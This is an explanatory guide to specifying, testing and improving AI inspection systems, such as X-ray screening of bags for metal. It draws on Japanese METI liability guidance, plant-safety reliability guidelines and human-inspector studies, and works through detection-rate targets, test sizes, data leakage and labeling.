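# Designing AI inspection and recognition systems: accuracy limits, realistic testing and the place of human judgment

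## What developers of inspection AI are asked to do

Inspection AI is software that learns from example data to judge, from images or similar sensor readings, whether something is present, such as a crack in a casting, a splinter of metal in food or a knife in a suitcase. People have long done this work by eye, and the reasons for handing it over are mostly practical. *外観検査(部品、不良品あり) AI導入ガイドブック* (2021), a guidebook for parts makers from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), opens with common problems. New inspectors take a long time to train, veterans struggle to pass on their skill, and checking every item is tiring. METI's rule of thumb is that a manufacturer should make at least 5,000 of an item a month, or find defects in at least 1% of them, before trying the guidebook's method. It advises firms below both thresholds to consider a different approach that learns from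 good items alone, presumably because a model cannot learn what a defect looks like from only a few examples.

Usually one business, the developer, builds and delivers the AI, and another, the operator, runs it in its own work. The developer knows the model and the operator knows the factory floor, but a defect can be missed because neither knows enough about the other's area.

METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) gives the plainest list of what each party should do. It explains how existing Japanese law would treat accidents involving AI. METI published it on 9 April, after work by a study group of legal and technical experts and about a month of public comment. METI wrote it partly because firms were holding back from AI because they had few court rulings to guide them. For a developer of inspection AI, the list has five items on building and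 testing the system and two on explaining it to the operator.

### From image to verdict

An X-ray machine that screens bags for metal sends a beam through each bag to a detector on the far side. Steel absorbs much more of the beam than cloth does, so a piece of steel leaves a distinct patch in the image. A model, usually a neural network, then analyses the image. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which the developer sets by training it on images that people have labelled "metal" or "clean".

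The model gives each image a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the image looks more like the ones with metal. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of metal, though people often read it that way. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the system flags every bag that scores above it and passes the rest. Lowering the threshold catches more metal but also stops more clean bags. Some lines use two thresholds. Bags that score below the lower one pass, bags that score above the higher one go to the reject bin, and a person checks the rest.

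Each bag ends in one of four ways. Suppose that an invented inspection line, the example line, handles 100,000 bags a year, and that 50 of them have metal inside. Suppose also that the AI flags 98% of the bags with metal and 1% of the clean ones. A year's work then looks like this:

| | AI flags the bag | AI passes the bag |
|---|---|---|
| **Metal inside (50 bags)** | 49 correct flags | 1 miss |
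| **Clean (99,950 bags)** | about 1,000 false alarms | about 98,950 correct passes |

The detection rate is the share of bags with metal that the AI flags, here 49 out of 50, or 98%. Engineers also call it recall or sensitivity. The remaining 2% is the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of clean bags that the AI flags, here 1%. Specificity is the share of clean bags that it passes, here 99%.

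Of the roughly 1,049 bags in the table that the AI flags, only 49 contain metal, so an inspector who opens the flagged bags will find metal in about one of every 21. This share, about 4.7%, is called precision in machine learning. It is low here, even though the AI is rather good, because clean bags outnumber bags with metal by two thousand to one.

Metal is so rare that the most obvious summary figure, the share of all bags that the AI judges correctly, is also misleading. That share is about 99% on the example line, but a machine that passed every bag would score 99.95% without detecting any metal.

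### The blade behind the component

METI presents its list alongside an invented accident, the fifth of seven hypothetical cases in the guidance. Company K inspects manufactured goods for other firms, using an X-ray device combined with an image-recognition AI from a developer, J. One customer, the bag maker L, has K check every bag for metal fragments. For L's work, K tuned the AI to detect about 98% of foreign objects of 1 mm or larger "under specific conditions". The AI did the first screening and sent images it could not classify confidently to a person. In this scenario, the arrangement was more accurate than the old all-human inspection and took about half the time.

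For three years there were no serious oversights. A few customers complained about scraps of paper or fabric, which an inspection for metal would not be expected to detect. In the fourth year, K missed a 2 cm box-cutter blade in a bag, and the blade injured V, a consumer who had bought the bag from L. Investigators checked the lot numbers and the AI's logs and found that the AI had let the blade through at the screening stage. They also found that the blade was within the range of objects the AI was meant to detect, but lay behind a component of the bag. The contract between K and L required "commercially reasonable care and skill" but set no numerical standard for K's inspections.

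An engineer will be more interested in how the blade got through than in who owes V compensation, which is a question of law. The few facts available allow a fair amount of inference about how it happened.

The problem was the blade's position rather than its size, since at 2 cm it was twenty times as long as the smallest object the AI had to find. An X-ray image of this kind flattens the bag, so everything along the path of the beam appears in the same spot, and a part of the bag can mask what lies in front of it or behind it. METI does not say what the "specific conditions" attached to the 98% were, and nothing in the case indicates whether anyone had measured the detection rate for hidden objects. The rate could be 98% across a test set but much lower for blades behind buckles, if the test set has few such blades.

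The human reviewers could not have caught the error either, because they never saw the image. K sent people the images that the AI scored as uncertain, so the model must have scored this bag as clearly clean. Such an error is a confident miss. A rule that sends only doubtful images to a person will let confident misses through, however skilled the reviewers are.

METI describes the miss as an event of extremely low probability, but the 98% figure means that one in fifty bags containing metal is missed. The two statements are consistent if METI means the chance per bag inspected, since most bags contain no metal. On the example line, one miss a year is one in 100,000 bags.

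Three years without a complaint is limited evidence of the AI's accuracy. If L's bags had contained metal as often as those on the example line, K would have faced 150 contaminated bags in that time. With a 2% chance of missing each one independently, the probability of missing none would be 0.98 to the power of 150, or about 5%. With only ten contaminated bags, it would be about 82%. METI gives no figure for how often metal got into L's bags, so the lack of complaints could be due to careful work in the sewing room as much as to a good AI. Some misses may also have gone unnoticed, because a complaint arises only when somebody finds the object.

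### The measures for J and for K

METI calls J's two groups design-related and explanation-related measures, and lists K's measures separately. The table below loosely matches the two lists by subject, and some of K's tasks would fit more than one row.

| | Developer J | Operator K |
|---|---|---|
| **Design** | Raise accuracy as far as development feasibly allows | Manage the models and thresholds in use; check whether the model's behaviour has changed or its performance has degraded |
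| | Test accuracy and stability in an environment close to real operating conditions | Confirm performance under the actual operating conditions, and continue the model's training there |
| | Identify conditions that make detection difficult, such as size, position and material | Consider whether an item suits AI inspection at all, and whether to use another inspection method as well |
| | Design the range of cases in which a person should judge | Set the range of human review appropriately |
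| | Correct defects on the basis of feedback from operators | Report significant misdetections to the developer, analyse causes and take corrective steps |
| **Explanation** | Explain performance limits and remaining risks clearly | Keep inspection images, judgment logs and review results, and be able to account for an incident |
| | State the situations and conditions in which a person should judge | Staff the review with people experienced in inspection |

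J's items depend on one another. The blade lay in a hidden position, and position is one of METI's three examples of a hard-to-detect condition. If J had found that weakness in testing, J could have designed the system to send every bag with a bulky component to a person, whatever the bag's score, or at least warned K. A developer who doesn't look for weaknesses has little basis for deciding where people should step in or for explaining the system's limits.

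METI's wording is vague throughout. It gives no figure for "feasible", doesn't specify how closely a test must match real conditions, and sets no minimum number of hard conditions to look for. Some of this vagueness is unavoidable in a list that has to fit many systems, and METI adds that the right measures depend on the AI's characteristics and the circumstances. Still, two developers could complete all seven items after doing very different amounts of work.

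METI's *AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 事務局説明資料* (2025), slides that ministry staff prepared for the study group's meeting of 1 October 2025, is an earlier draft. It uses the same example with different letters for the companies, and groups the developer's measures into design, warnings and continuous monitoring. Monitoring included both fixing defects that users report and detecting changes in the model's behaviour and losses of performance. The April 2026 version removes the monitoring group, lists fixing reported defects under design, and assigns watching for change only to K.

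That makes J's fifth measure heavily dependent on K, because J corrects what K reports and K can report only what K notices. K can easily notice a false alarm, since somebody opens the bag and finds nothing, but a missed blade can leave the building without K knowing.

### "Precision" and "accuracy"

The first design measure in METI's English translation is "Improvement of precision within developmentally feasible bounds". "Precision" here translates *seido* (精度), which METI (2026) uses in the Japanese original as a general term for how well a system judges. It does not have the narrower machine-learning meaning, which would be the share of flagged bags that really contain metal. The translators render the same word as "accuracy" in "accuracy and safety", the heading of a passage in an earlier chapter. The translation is provisional, and METI refers readers to the Japanese text.

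The mix-up could do real damage. In the example line, the AI finds 49 of 50 contaminated bags a year and raises about 1,000 false alarms. If the developer raises the threshold, the AI might find only 40 of the 50, while false alarms fall to 100. Precision in the machine-learning sense would rise from 4.7% to about 29%, so on a literal reading the developer would have done what the ministry wanted. But the AI would miss ten contaminated bags a year instead of one, which would make the system much worse for the people who buy the bags.

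"Accuracy" is therefore the better English word for what METI wants raised, as long as it isn't taken to mean the share of all bags judged correctly. A machine can reach 99.95% on that measure by clearing every bag without inspecting it. In practice, a developer has to raise the detection rate and lower the false alarm rate, or improve one without worsening the other too much.

The Japanese word for "misdetection" is *gokenchi* (誤検知), which engineers often use only for false alarms. METI uses it for the missed blade, so its references to reducing misdetection include reducing misses.

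### A voluntary list

METI states that the guidance presents views on existing tort law, the law of wrongs outside contract, and "does not establish new rules". Courts may disagree with it. A developer who omits one of the seven measures does not automatically breach a duty of care, but having taken them can count in the developer's favour.

In case 5, METI applied the existing *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2*, dated 31 March 2026, to a particular machine. The guidelines are by METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). The two ministries describe them as "non-binding soft law" and ask firms to match their precautions to the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that the benefits lost to too many precautions can outweigh what those precautions save.

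The guidelines cover AI of every kind, so they are general. Developers should set performance requirements for both expected conditions and unexpected environments. They should keep records that allow later checking, because an AI's performance may change once it is in use. They should tell others about foreseeable risks, the range of uses in which the AI is safe, and the causes of failures. The guidelines don't mention specific risks such as objects behind buckles, but the case 5 list describes foreseeable risks in terms of size, position and material.

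The ministries divide the work among three roles, which MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026) lays out along a line from data collection to daily use:

- An AI developer collects and prepares data, trains the model, checks it through trials and builds a system around it. The developer's responsibility for maintaining and improving the model continues after delivery.
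- An AI provider builds the AI into a product or a business process, verifies that it works there, and then supplies it, supports it or runs it as a service.
- An AI business user uses the AI in the way the provider intended, keeps it running normally, and tells the provider when the surroundings change.

One company can hold more than one role. K is both provider and business user, because its quality-management division installs J's AI in the X-ray system and hands it to the inspection division. The term "operator" covers both roles. This arrangement is simpler than many real ones, where a separate firm integrates the AI and the developer never meets the people on the production line. METI's study group deliberately left out cases involving three separate companies or open-source AI.

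The guidelines code each item D for developers, P for providers or U for business users. In the final case 5 table, METI links J's design measures to one D item, on verifiability, and otherwise to P and U items. It links J's explanation measures only to P items. The October 2025 slides cited the developer items on safe development, proper use, verifiability and information for others. METI gives no reason for the change, but a developer who wants the fuller text will find the older references more useful.

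### Where the guidelines came from

Version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business, released in April 2024, merged three earlier documents. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, by the METI official 飯野 (2024), lists them as MIC's guidelines for AI development (July 2017), MIC's guidelines for AI use (August 2019), and version 1.1 of METI's governance guidelines (January 2022).

The testing items on the list have precedents in more technical guidelines. AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第1版* (2020), the Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, came out in June 2020. AIST, Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, wrote it with the National Institute of Informatics and a committee from companies and universities, under a contract from the state development agency NEDO. It also binds only those who choose to adopt it. By August 2022 the institute had reached a third edition,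 AIST's *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第3版* (2022). Japanese authorities applied the same approach to refineries and chemical works in guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety, whose second edition dates from March 2021. METI's case 5 table refers only to the AI Guidelines for Business, so any influence from this technical work is indirect.

K and L settled for reasonable care, and their contract set no detection rate. The most recent document, *AI品質合意フレームワーク解説書* (2026) by AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ (AI Quality Management Initiative), addresses this gap. It explains how businesses can agree on the quality of an AI system and includes a sheet for recording the requirements.

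## Set the accuracy required and the test that can prove it

METI does not explain where the 98% detection rate of J's AI came from. It may just be the model's score in trials. Using that score as the target is easy but poor practice, because it doesn't show whether 98% is enough.

### From a purpose to a target

Japan's refineries and chemical works have a more deliberate method, set out in *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. The guidelines adapt AIST's quality guideline to plant equipment. Plant owners had been reluctant to use AI whose reliability nobody had assessed. One said the company would leave only non-critical equipment to AI, and that such equipment might not need inspecting anyway.

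The method works down through three levels of quality. "Quality in use" is what the whole system has to achieve for its users, in their own words. "External quality" is what the AI component has to output to achieve this. "Internal quality" covers how the developer builds, tests and maintains the component, including the choice of training data. The first two levels each have separate targets for "risk avoidance" and "performance". Risk avoidance concerns single misjudgments that could injure someone or cause serious losses. Performance concerns the long-run average, where an individual mistake matters little.

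One of the council's examples is pipe inspection. Engineers regularly check the outside of every pipe for corrosion, which is slow and requires scaffolding for high pipes. In the example, a camera, perhaps on a drone, photographs the pipes instead. A model trained on labelled photographs then sorts the new ones into "visual inspection required" and "not required". An engineer checks the images in the "required" group and decides which pipes to visit.

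| | What the plant needs | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk avoidance** | Overlook no pipe that needs a visual inspection | Reduce as far as possible the share of such pipes that it marks "not required" |
| **Performance** | Cut the number of visual inspections | Keep within a certain range the share of other pipes that it marks "required" |

The right-hand column gives two targets, one for misses and one for false alarms. Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC used a variant in which the model graded corrosion A, B or C, and they limited how often it graded a C pipe as A or B. Their case is one of seven practical examples that came with the second edition, according to *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*.

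There are still no numbers in the table, and the council leaves them out on purpose at this stage. The developer and the plant owner first work out how much harm a miss could do and whether a person would have a chance to catch it. A simplified version of the council's grid looks like this:

| Worst likely result of a misjudgment | Nobody checks the AI's result | A person confirms each result | The AI only supplies background information |
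|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | Full safety assessment | Full safety assessment | Full safety assessment |
| Injury needing treatment, or direct damage of ¥10 million or more | Full safety assessment | Full safety assessment | Level 0.2 |
| Scratches, or direct damage below ¥10 million | Full safety assessment | Level 0.2 | Level 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | Level 0 | Level 0 | Level 0 |

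A higher level means stricter requirements for the data, the model and the testing. The pipe example belongs in the "nobody checks" column. An engineer looks at every image the AI flags, but the misses are among the pipes it marks "not required", which no engineer sees. The blade in L's bag was missed in a similar way.

A full safety assessment uses the engineering standards for protective equipment, which rank safety functions from 1 to 4. The council does not allow AI to perform a function ranked 2 or higher. For a rank 1 function that is seldom called on, the standards give an average failure probability of 1% to 10% per call, and the council suggests this range as a reference for numerical targets. J's 2% miss rate would fall within this range, but that would not be enough to meet the standards, which require other techniques for software because its failure probabilities are so hard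 to set.

The plant owner and the developer can wait to agree on a firm accuracy figure until the developer is building the model and they have trial results. This is practical, since nobody knows beforehand what the data will support, but it risks setting the target at whatever the model can do. If the trial produces 93%, then 93% may begin to look like what the plant needs. A developer can guard against this by agreeing with the operator, before the trial, on a detection rate below which the system would be useless.

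The performance target has its own levels, which depend mainly on how binding the target is. Level 2 applies when the operator cannot run the system without meeting a certain figure, or when the contract states one. Level 1 applies when the developer promises only best efforts, and level 0 applies when the project sets no figure, such as in a trial. The Liaison Council also uses level 2 when the figure is demanding, even if the developer promises only best efforts. If the risk and performance levels differ in strictness, the stricter one applies.

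Some plant owners ask for 100% accuracy because 100% safety is their guiding principle. The council says this is impossible in principle, since training data are only samples of reality, and that insisting on it can stall a project. It recommends giving the AI less responsibility and using interlocks, separate alarms and human checks to guard against its mistakes. The same approach would help K. Suppose a separate metal detector caught nine in ten of the objects that the AI missed. An AI detection rate of 80% would then be enough, because the two machines together would find 98%.

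### What an average inspector would find

The accuracy target also has to compare well with the performance of the people whose work the AI takes over. METI considers it reasonable to leave a judgment to an AI if the AI's work is at least as good as that of a reasonable person doing the same job. A Japanese court has ruled on what such a person would achieve when inspecting bags by X-ray.

The Tokyo District Court gave the judgment on 14 March 2014, in a case similar to METI's invented one. A company asked a firm with X-ray equipment to check bags and other products for metal. They made the agreement orally and agreed nothing about accuracy. The firm had a designated employee watch the screen carefully for foreign objects. The customer later sued, claiming the inspections had breached the agreement.

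The court held that the firm had to meet the accuracy at which a person of average attentiveness would typically detect most of the foreign objects detectable in that kind of work, and that it had not promised to find every one. METI does not report who won the case.

This is hard to turn into a number. "Most" could mean 60% or 95%, and people could disagree about whether a blade behind a buckle is "detectable". METI concludes that an AI with a very high detection rate, like J's, would exceed the court's standard, but it cites no measurements of human inspectors.

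The court had to use the average inspector as its standard because the parties had not agreed on a more exact one. METI would judge J's accuracy partly by what J and K had agreed, so both would benefit from a contract that specifies a detection rate, the objects and conditions it applies to, and the test that will decide whether the AI meets it.

METI notes that more accurate systems may replace human performance as the standard of comparison once they are widespread and people expect firms to use them. An operator choosing among several products may then have to consider which performs best. An AI that only just outperforms a person today could later fall below the standard, even if its performance doesn't change.

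METI also warns against applying case 5 too widely. K was responsible only for the inspection L had hired it to do, so members of the study group thought the standard expected of K was not particularly high. A firm that inspects brake parts should probably not base its accuracy target on this case, which concerned handbags.

### How well people inspect

*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, gives error rates of 20% to 30% as typical for human inspectors in most tasks, citing 1975 work by Drury and Fox. Rates as low as one in 1,000 occur mainly in very simple accept-or-reject tasks. The paper also criticizes the engineers who write inspection procedures for often assuming that inspectors will be 100% accurate.

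For *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories had 82 inspectors of nuclear weapons parts examine 140 items for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective items, against an industry average of 80%. They also rejected 35% of the good ones, a rate See describes as unusual for visual inspection. In most manufacturing, inspectors miss defects much more often than they reject good parts. Perhaps these inspectors would rather scrap a good part than pass a defective one.

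In *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, a set of slides on the experiment's design, See (2014) specified inspectors with at least a year's experience and trained them to 90% accuracy before they began. They spent about a minute on each part, a small foil tab. Even so, their accuracy in preliminary results ranged from roughly 10% to 90%, depending on the type of defect.

Inspectors also differ greatly from one another. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996) describes a test of twelve experienced inspectors from four airlines. In one task they searched riveted panels that contained 117 potentially visible cracks. The best inspector found 77 and the worst found 22. False calls ranged from 2 to 40, out of 382 places without a crack. One inspector found 69 cracks with 2 false calls, while another found 73 with 40.

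Many of the cracks were shorter than those airlines count on finding when they plan inspections, so the test probably understates how well these inspectors would do on the cracks that matter most. It is better evidence of how much inspectors vary. Their results ranged from 22 to 77, which makes it difficult to say what a person of average attentiveness would find. FAA researchers estimated the crack length that a typical inspector would find 90% of the time. They calculated that a second group of twelve would count as different only if its figure were at least 27% lower or 37% higher. A developer who compares an AI with only two or three of the operator's staff will therefore learn little about the benchmark.

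None of these experiments involved X-ray images of bags. K would get the best comparison by giving its own inspectors the same test bags as the AI, at their normal working speed, and recording both misses and false alarms. A detection rate alone could be very misleading, because inspectors who performed like those in See's study would find 42 or 43 of the 50 contaminated bags on the example line each year but would also stop about 35,000 clean ones.

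The studies suggest that 98% is far better than most people manage, but they also show that human accuracy can be a low benchmark. An inspector who finds 80% of the metal would let ten contaminated bags a year through on the example line. L's customers would hardly call that safe, so it is best to treat the human figure as a minimum and base the target on the purpose of the inspection.

### Two figures for the example line

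Suppose L decides that, on average, no more than one bag a year with metal in it may leave the line. About 50 arrive with metal inside, so the AI can miss at most one of them, which gives a detection rate of 98%. Suppose also that K can spare 100 hours a year for opening flagged bags, and that each takes two minutes. K can then open 3,000 bags, which allows a false alarm rate of about 3%. This is looser than the 1% in the earlier table for this line, and a year's work now looks like this:

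| | AI flags the bag | AI passes the bag |
|---|---|---|
| **Metal inside (50 bags)** | 49 | 1 |
| **Clean (99,950 bags)** | about 3,000 | about 96,950 |

With the looser false alarm rate, about one in 62 flagged bags contains metal, down from one in 21. Among all bags before inspection, the share is one in 2,000, which is called the base rate. A flagged bag is therefore about 32 times as likely to contain metal as an uninspected one, but it is still almost certainly clean.

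If half the bags in a test set contained metal, about 97% of the same AI's flags would be correct, and a developer could truthfully advertise that figure. A target should therefore consist of a detection rate and a false alarm rate, because neither changes with the proportion of contaminated bags, as long as the kinds of bags stay the same.

The base rate still matters when choosing the target. If a change of supplier meant that 200 bags a year arrived with metal inside, an AI with a 98% detection rate would miss four of them, and L would need 99.5% to get back to missing one. A developer should ask the operator how often defects occur, even if the answer is a rough guess.

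L should also understand that one miss a year is an average. With 50 contaminated bags a year and a 2% chance of missing each, there would be no misses in about 36% of years and two or more in about 26%.

### How many contaminated bags a test needs

Suppose J tests the AI on 50 contaminated bags and it finds 49, or 98%. This result shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true detection rate is at least about 91%, so it does not prove that the AI meets the target. An AI with a true rate of about 91% would find at least 49 of the 50 bags in one test out of 20. At that rate, the example line would miss four or five contaminated bags a year.

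A common way to choose a larger test is to allow no misses at all. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, describe this method, called the success-run theorem, for the inspection of high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers. If the true detection rate is R, the chance of finding all of n contaminated items is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. The test should be long enough that an AI at the minimum acceptable rate would have only a small chance of passing. For a confidence level C, that chance is 1 − C, which gives:

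n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For a detection rate of 98% and 95% confidence, n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.98), or 148.3. Rounded up, that means the AI must find all 149 contaminated bags in the test. Zanon Diaz and colleagues give 95% confidence and 99% reliability (here, the detection rate) as typical values for high-risk inspections, which would require 299 items.

The 95% confidence means that an AI with a true detection rate of exactly 98% would fail the test 95% of the time. Their explanation, that 95% of repeated validations would correctly confirm the method's performance, is not quite right. The difference matters to a developer because even an AI with a true detection rate of 99% would have only a 22% chance of passing by finding all 149.

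Allowing a miss or two makes the test fairer to a good AI, but it takes more bags:

| Misses allowed | Contaminated bags needed to show 98% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 99% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 32% | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 39% | 79% |

J has to choose a row before the test starts. If J began with 149 bags and added 87 more after a single miss to reach the second row, an AI at exactly 98% would have about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. More extensions would raise that chance further.

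The example line would take three years to supply 149 contaminated bags, even if somebody found every one, so J would have to plant metal in clean bags. Zanon Diaz and colleagues cite industry guidance that accepts artificial defects when real ones are unavailable. The guidance recommends that 25% to 50% of the test items be defective, including some borderline cases. A test set with 149 contaminated bags would therefore have between 298 and 596 bags in total.

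Clean bags are plentiful, so the false alarm rate is easier to estimate precisely, and J could add many more of them to the test. If the AI flags 30 out of 1,000 clean bags, J can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 4%. For J to show that the rate is below 3%, the AI would have to flag fewer than 3% of the clean bags in the test.

A pass applies only to the mix of objects and bags that J tested. Proving 98% for blades behind buckles alone would take another 149 test cases.

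### When 149 images are fewer than 149 tests

The formula assumes that the items are independent, meaning that at a given overall detection rate, the chance of detecting one item doesn't depend on whether the AI detected another. Suppose J hides ten blades in ten bags and X-rays each bag 15 times, turning it slightly each time. This gives 150 images, one more than the formula requires. But if the AI detects a blade from one angle, it will probably detect it from the next. In the worst case, the 150 images amount to only ten tests, and detecting all ten blades shows only that the detection rate is at least about 74%.

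Bags from one production lot can cause the same problem because they may share a buckle, a lining and an X-ray machine setting. An AI that inspects one correctly may then inspect them all correctly. It is safer to spread the 149 over many lots and to count bags and objects rather than images.

A different problem, called leakage, arises when bags from the same lot appear in both the training data and the test. If J shuffles all the images and sets aside a random fifth for testing, the model will have trained on near-copies of many test images. It may do well on the test because it has learned what the buckles in those lots look like, then fail when L changes the buckle. Adding more images from the same lots does not fix this and only makes J more confident in a figure that is too high.

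The remedy is to assign whole lots to either training or testing. J should do this before making any cropped or rotated copies of the images. Otherwise, a copy of a test image can end up in the training data. Ideally, the test lots should also be newer than the training lots, because the AI will be used on bags made after its training.

Information can also leak through the developer. If J runs the test, adjusts the threshold, and runs it again on the same bags, the threshold gradually comes to fit those bags. J should choose the model and the threshold on separate data and use the test set only at the end.

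A developer who keeps trying can pass by luck, even with fresh bags for each attempt. Suppose J builds ten versions of the AI, each with a true detection rate of exactly 98%, and tests each one on a new set of 149 contaminated bags. The chance that at least one version will pass is about 40%. K should therefore ask how many versions J tested, as well as how the version that passed scored.

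## Raise accuracy, and show where further gains stop

The target for the example line is a 98% detection rate with at most 3% false alarms. Suppose J's first version of the AI detects only 90% at 3% false alarms. It would miss five contaminated bags a year instead of one. METI asks J to raise accuracy "within developmentally feasible bounds", so J needs to know why the AI misses these bags, which causes are worth removing, and when it is reasonable to stop.

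### Why a lower threshold is not enough

The quickest response is to lower the threshold, but the false alarm rate then rises along with the detection rate.

The better the AI separates bags with metal from clean bags, the smaller the trade-off. Suppose the scores of clean bags form a bell curve, and the scores of bags with metal form another of the same width, centered at a higher score. If the AI detects 90% of bags with metal at a 3% false-alarm rate, the centers of the curves are about 3.2 standard deviations apart. That distance determines which pairs of detection and false-alarm rates J can get by moving the threshold. Engineers plot these pairs as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An AI that separates the centers by 3.9 standard deviations would detect 98% of bags with metal at the same false-alarm rate.

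| False alarm rate | Hours a year spent opening clean bags | First AI finds | Improved AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 33 | 40 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| 3% | about 100 | 45 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 13.4% | about 450 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

J could reach 49 bags with the first AI, but K's staff would spend about 450 hours a year opening clean bags, and they have only 100 hours. The improved AI reaches 49 bags within those 100 hours. Only better images, labels, data or models can produce that improvement. Real scores rarely form such neat curves, so J should plot its own curves using bags kept out of both the training and the final test.

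Developers often quote the area under this curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bag with metal scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUROC is 98.7% for the first AI and 99.7% for the improved one. At a 3% false alarm rate, that one-point difference means one miss a year instead of five. J should compare versions at the false alarm rate K can accept.

### Start with the image

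No training can recover what the detector didn't record, so J should look at the images first. J can show an experienced inspector the images of the bags the AI missed, point out where the metal is, and ask whether it is visible. If the inspector can't see it even with the contrast turned up, the problem is probably the image. J should also compare the pixel values on and around the object, because software can pick up differences too faint for the eye. Scanning the same blade in an empty tray and then behind a buckle will show whether the buckle hides it.

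Hiding an object behind metal makes it much harder to detect by X-ray, because the metal absorbs most of the rays and leaves fewer for the object to block. If 10,000 photons reach each pixel through cloth, a thin steel shaving that removes 5% of them lowers the count by 500. The count varies at random by about its square root, 100, so the shaving stands out at five times the noise. Behind a metal buckle that lets only 1% through, about 100 photons arrive and the noise is 10. The shaving then removes only 5 photons, half the noise, and making it stand out as before would take 100 times the exposure. A box-cutter blade is much easier to detect because it is thicker and covers many pixels.

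A second X-ray view from the side is usually more practical than a huge exposure, because the buckle and the shaving no longer line up in that view. But it needs a second source and detector, or a second pass through the machine, which makes it one of the more expensive remedies.

Sometimes the detector records an object but the software loses it by shrinking the image, because many models take only small images. In *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios and Evaluation Metrics to Address the Ambiguity* (2026), for example, researchers shrank product photographs to 256 by 256 pixels for some models. If J shrank an image of a 60 cm wide bag to that size, each pixel would cover 2.3 mm, and a 1 mm fragment would be less than half a pixel across.

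The remedy is to cut the image into tiles and examine each at a higher resolution. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer et al., 2026), an entry to an industrial inspection contest, used overlapping tiles of 640 by 640 pixels. Tiling improved results for most products but not for fabric or glass vials, perhaps because each tile shows less of the whole. The main drawback is the extra computing time, which matters on a fast line.

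### Check that the labels agree

J knows which test bags contain metal because J put it there. A developer of AI that looks for scratches can't be as certain which items are defective, because somebody has to decide how deep a scratch must be to count. If experienced inspectors disagree, the AI trains on contradictory examples, and the test counts some of its correct answers as errors. If 5% of the test items labeled "defective" are actually good, an AI that judges every item correctly will appear to have a detection rate of 95%.

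Having two inspectors label the same images separately shows how consistent their labels are. Suppose each calls 40 of 200 images defective, and 28 of those are the same images. Their labels match on 176 images, or 88%, but they agree on only 28 of the 52 images that at least one of them called defective. Two people who each picked 40 images at random would agree on 68% of the 200 on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.63 here, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

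A written limit, such as "any scratch longer than 2 mm", and a tray of reference samples will settle many of the disputes over labels, and a third inspector can decide the rest. At ten seconds an image, two people need a combined 28 hours or so to each label the same 5,000 images. This labeling costs less than most changes to the machine, but it can't help when nobody can see the defect in the image.

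Labels also go out of date when a customer changes what it will accept. *Novel Anomaly Detection Scenarios* simulates a stricter specification using 40 generated images of flaws. It puts 20 of them in the training data, then removes those 20 once the new specification counts them as defects. A developer who doesn't record which rule each label followed will struggle to find the labels that need changing, and may go on training the AI to accept scratches that the customer now rejects.

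### Find out whether more defects would help

Defects may be too rare for the AI to have learned what they look like. J can test this by training the AI on a quarter of its defect examples, then half, then all of them. If the detection rate goes from 80% to 86% to 90%, doubling the examples again will probably help. If it goes from 89% to 90% to 90%, more of the same examples will be a waste of money, although different examples, such as blades behind buckles, might still help.

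J's remedy is to plant metal in more bags. At five minutes a bag, 400 more examples take about 33 hours. Other developers can't easily make realistic defects, or don't know which defects to make. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) argues that a manufacturer can hardly identify every possible defect before production starts. In one of the contests it describes, the AI therefore trains only on images of good products and flags anything that differs from them.

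The entry by Roming and colleagues, for example, uses a general vision model to turn each small patch of the good images into a list of numbers, and stores a varied selection of these lists. It converts each new image the same way, then measures how far each patch's list is from the nearest stored ones. A large distance means the patch looks unlike anything in the good products. This method needs no examples of defects, but the system often failed to detect that something was missing, such as the contents of an empty vial. It also missed very thin scratches and a single hair in fruit jelly.

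The other way to address the shortage is to make artificial images. This is fairly easy with X-rays, because the fraction of the beam that passes through two overlapping objects is the product of the fractions that pass through each. J can scan a blade alone and use multiplication to add it to thousands of images of clean bags, at any angle and in any position. However, the AI may learn to recognize signs of the editing instead of the blade. For example, if the noise stops at the blade's edge in every training image, the AI may rely on that pattern, which doesn't appear in real images.

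So the test has to use real defects. *MIRAGE* (2026) takes a sensible approach. It compares four ways of generating defects by training a detector on normal images plus 100 generated ones per product, then testing it on two public collections of product photographs. It also includes people's judgments of the images, but an image can look convincing and still be useless for training the detector. For developers who want to combine synthetic and real defects, *ISP-AD* (2025) offers a dataset from a factory floor that contains both.

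Even "real" defects may not have arisen during production. *ISP-AD* classes the 1,258 defective images in MVTec AD, the best-known public benchmark in this field, as manually produced, meaning that people damaged the products on purpose.

### Try a stronger model

If the images, labels and examples are sound, J should run the AI on its own training images. If it misses visible metal even there, it is too weak or needs longer training. If it does well there but badly on new bags, it has probably memorized the training set, and a larger model could make that worse. J should then run at least one strong public model on the same bags, which takes an engineer a few days.

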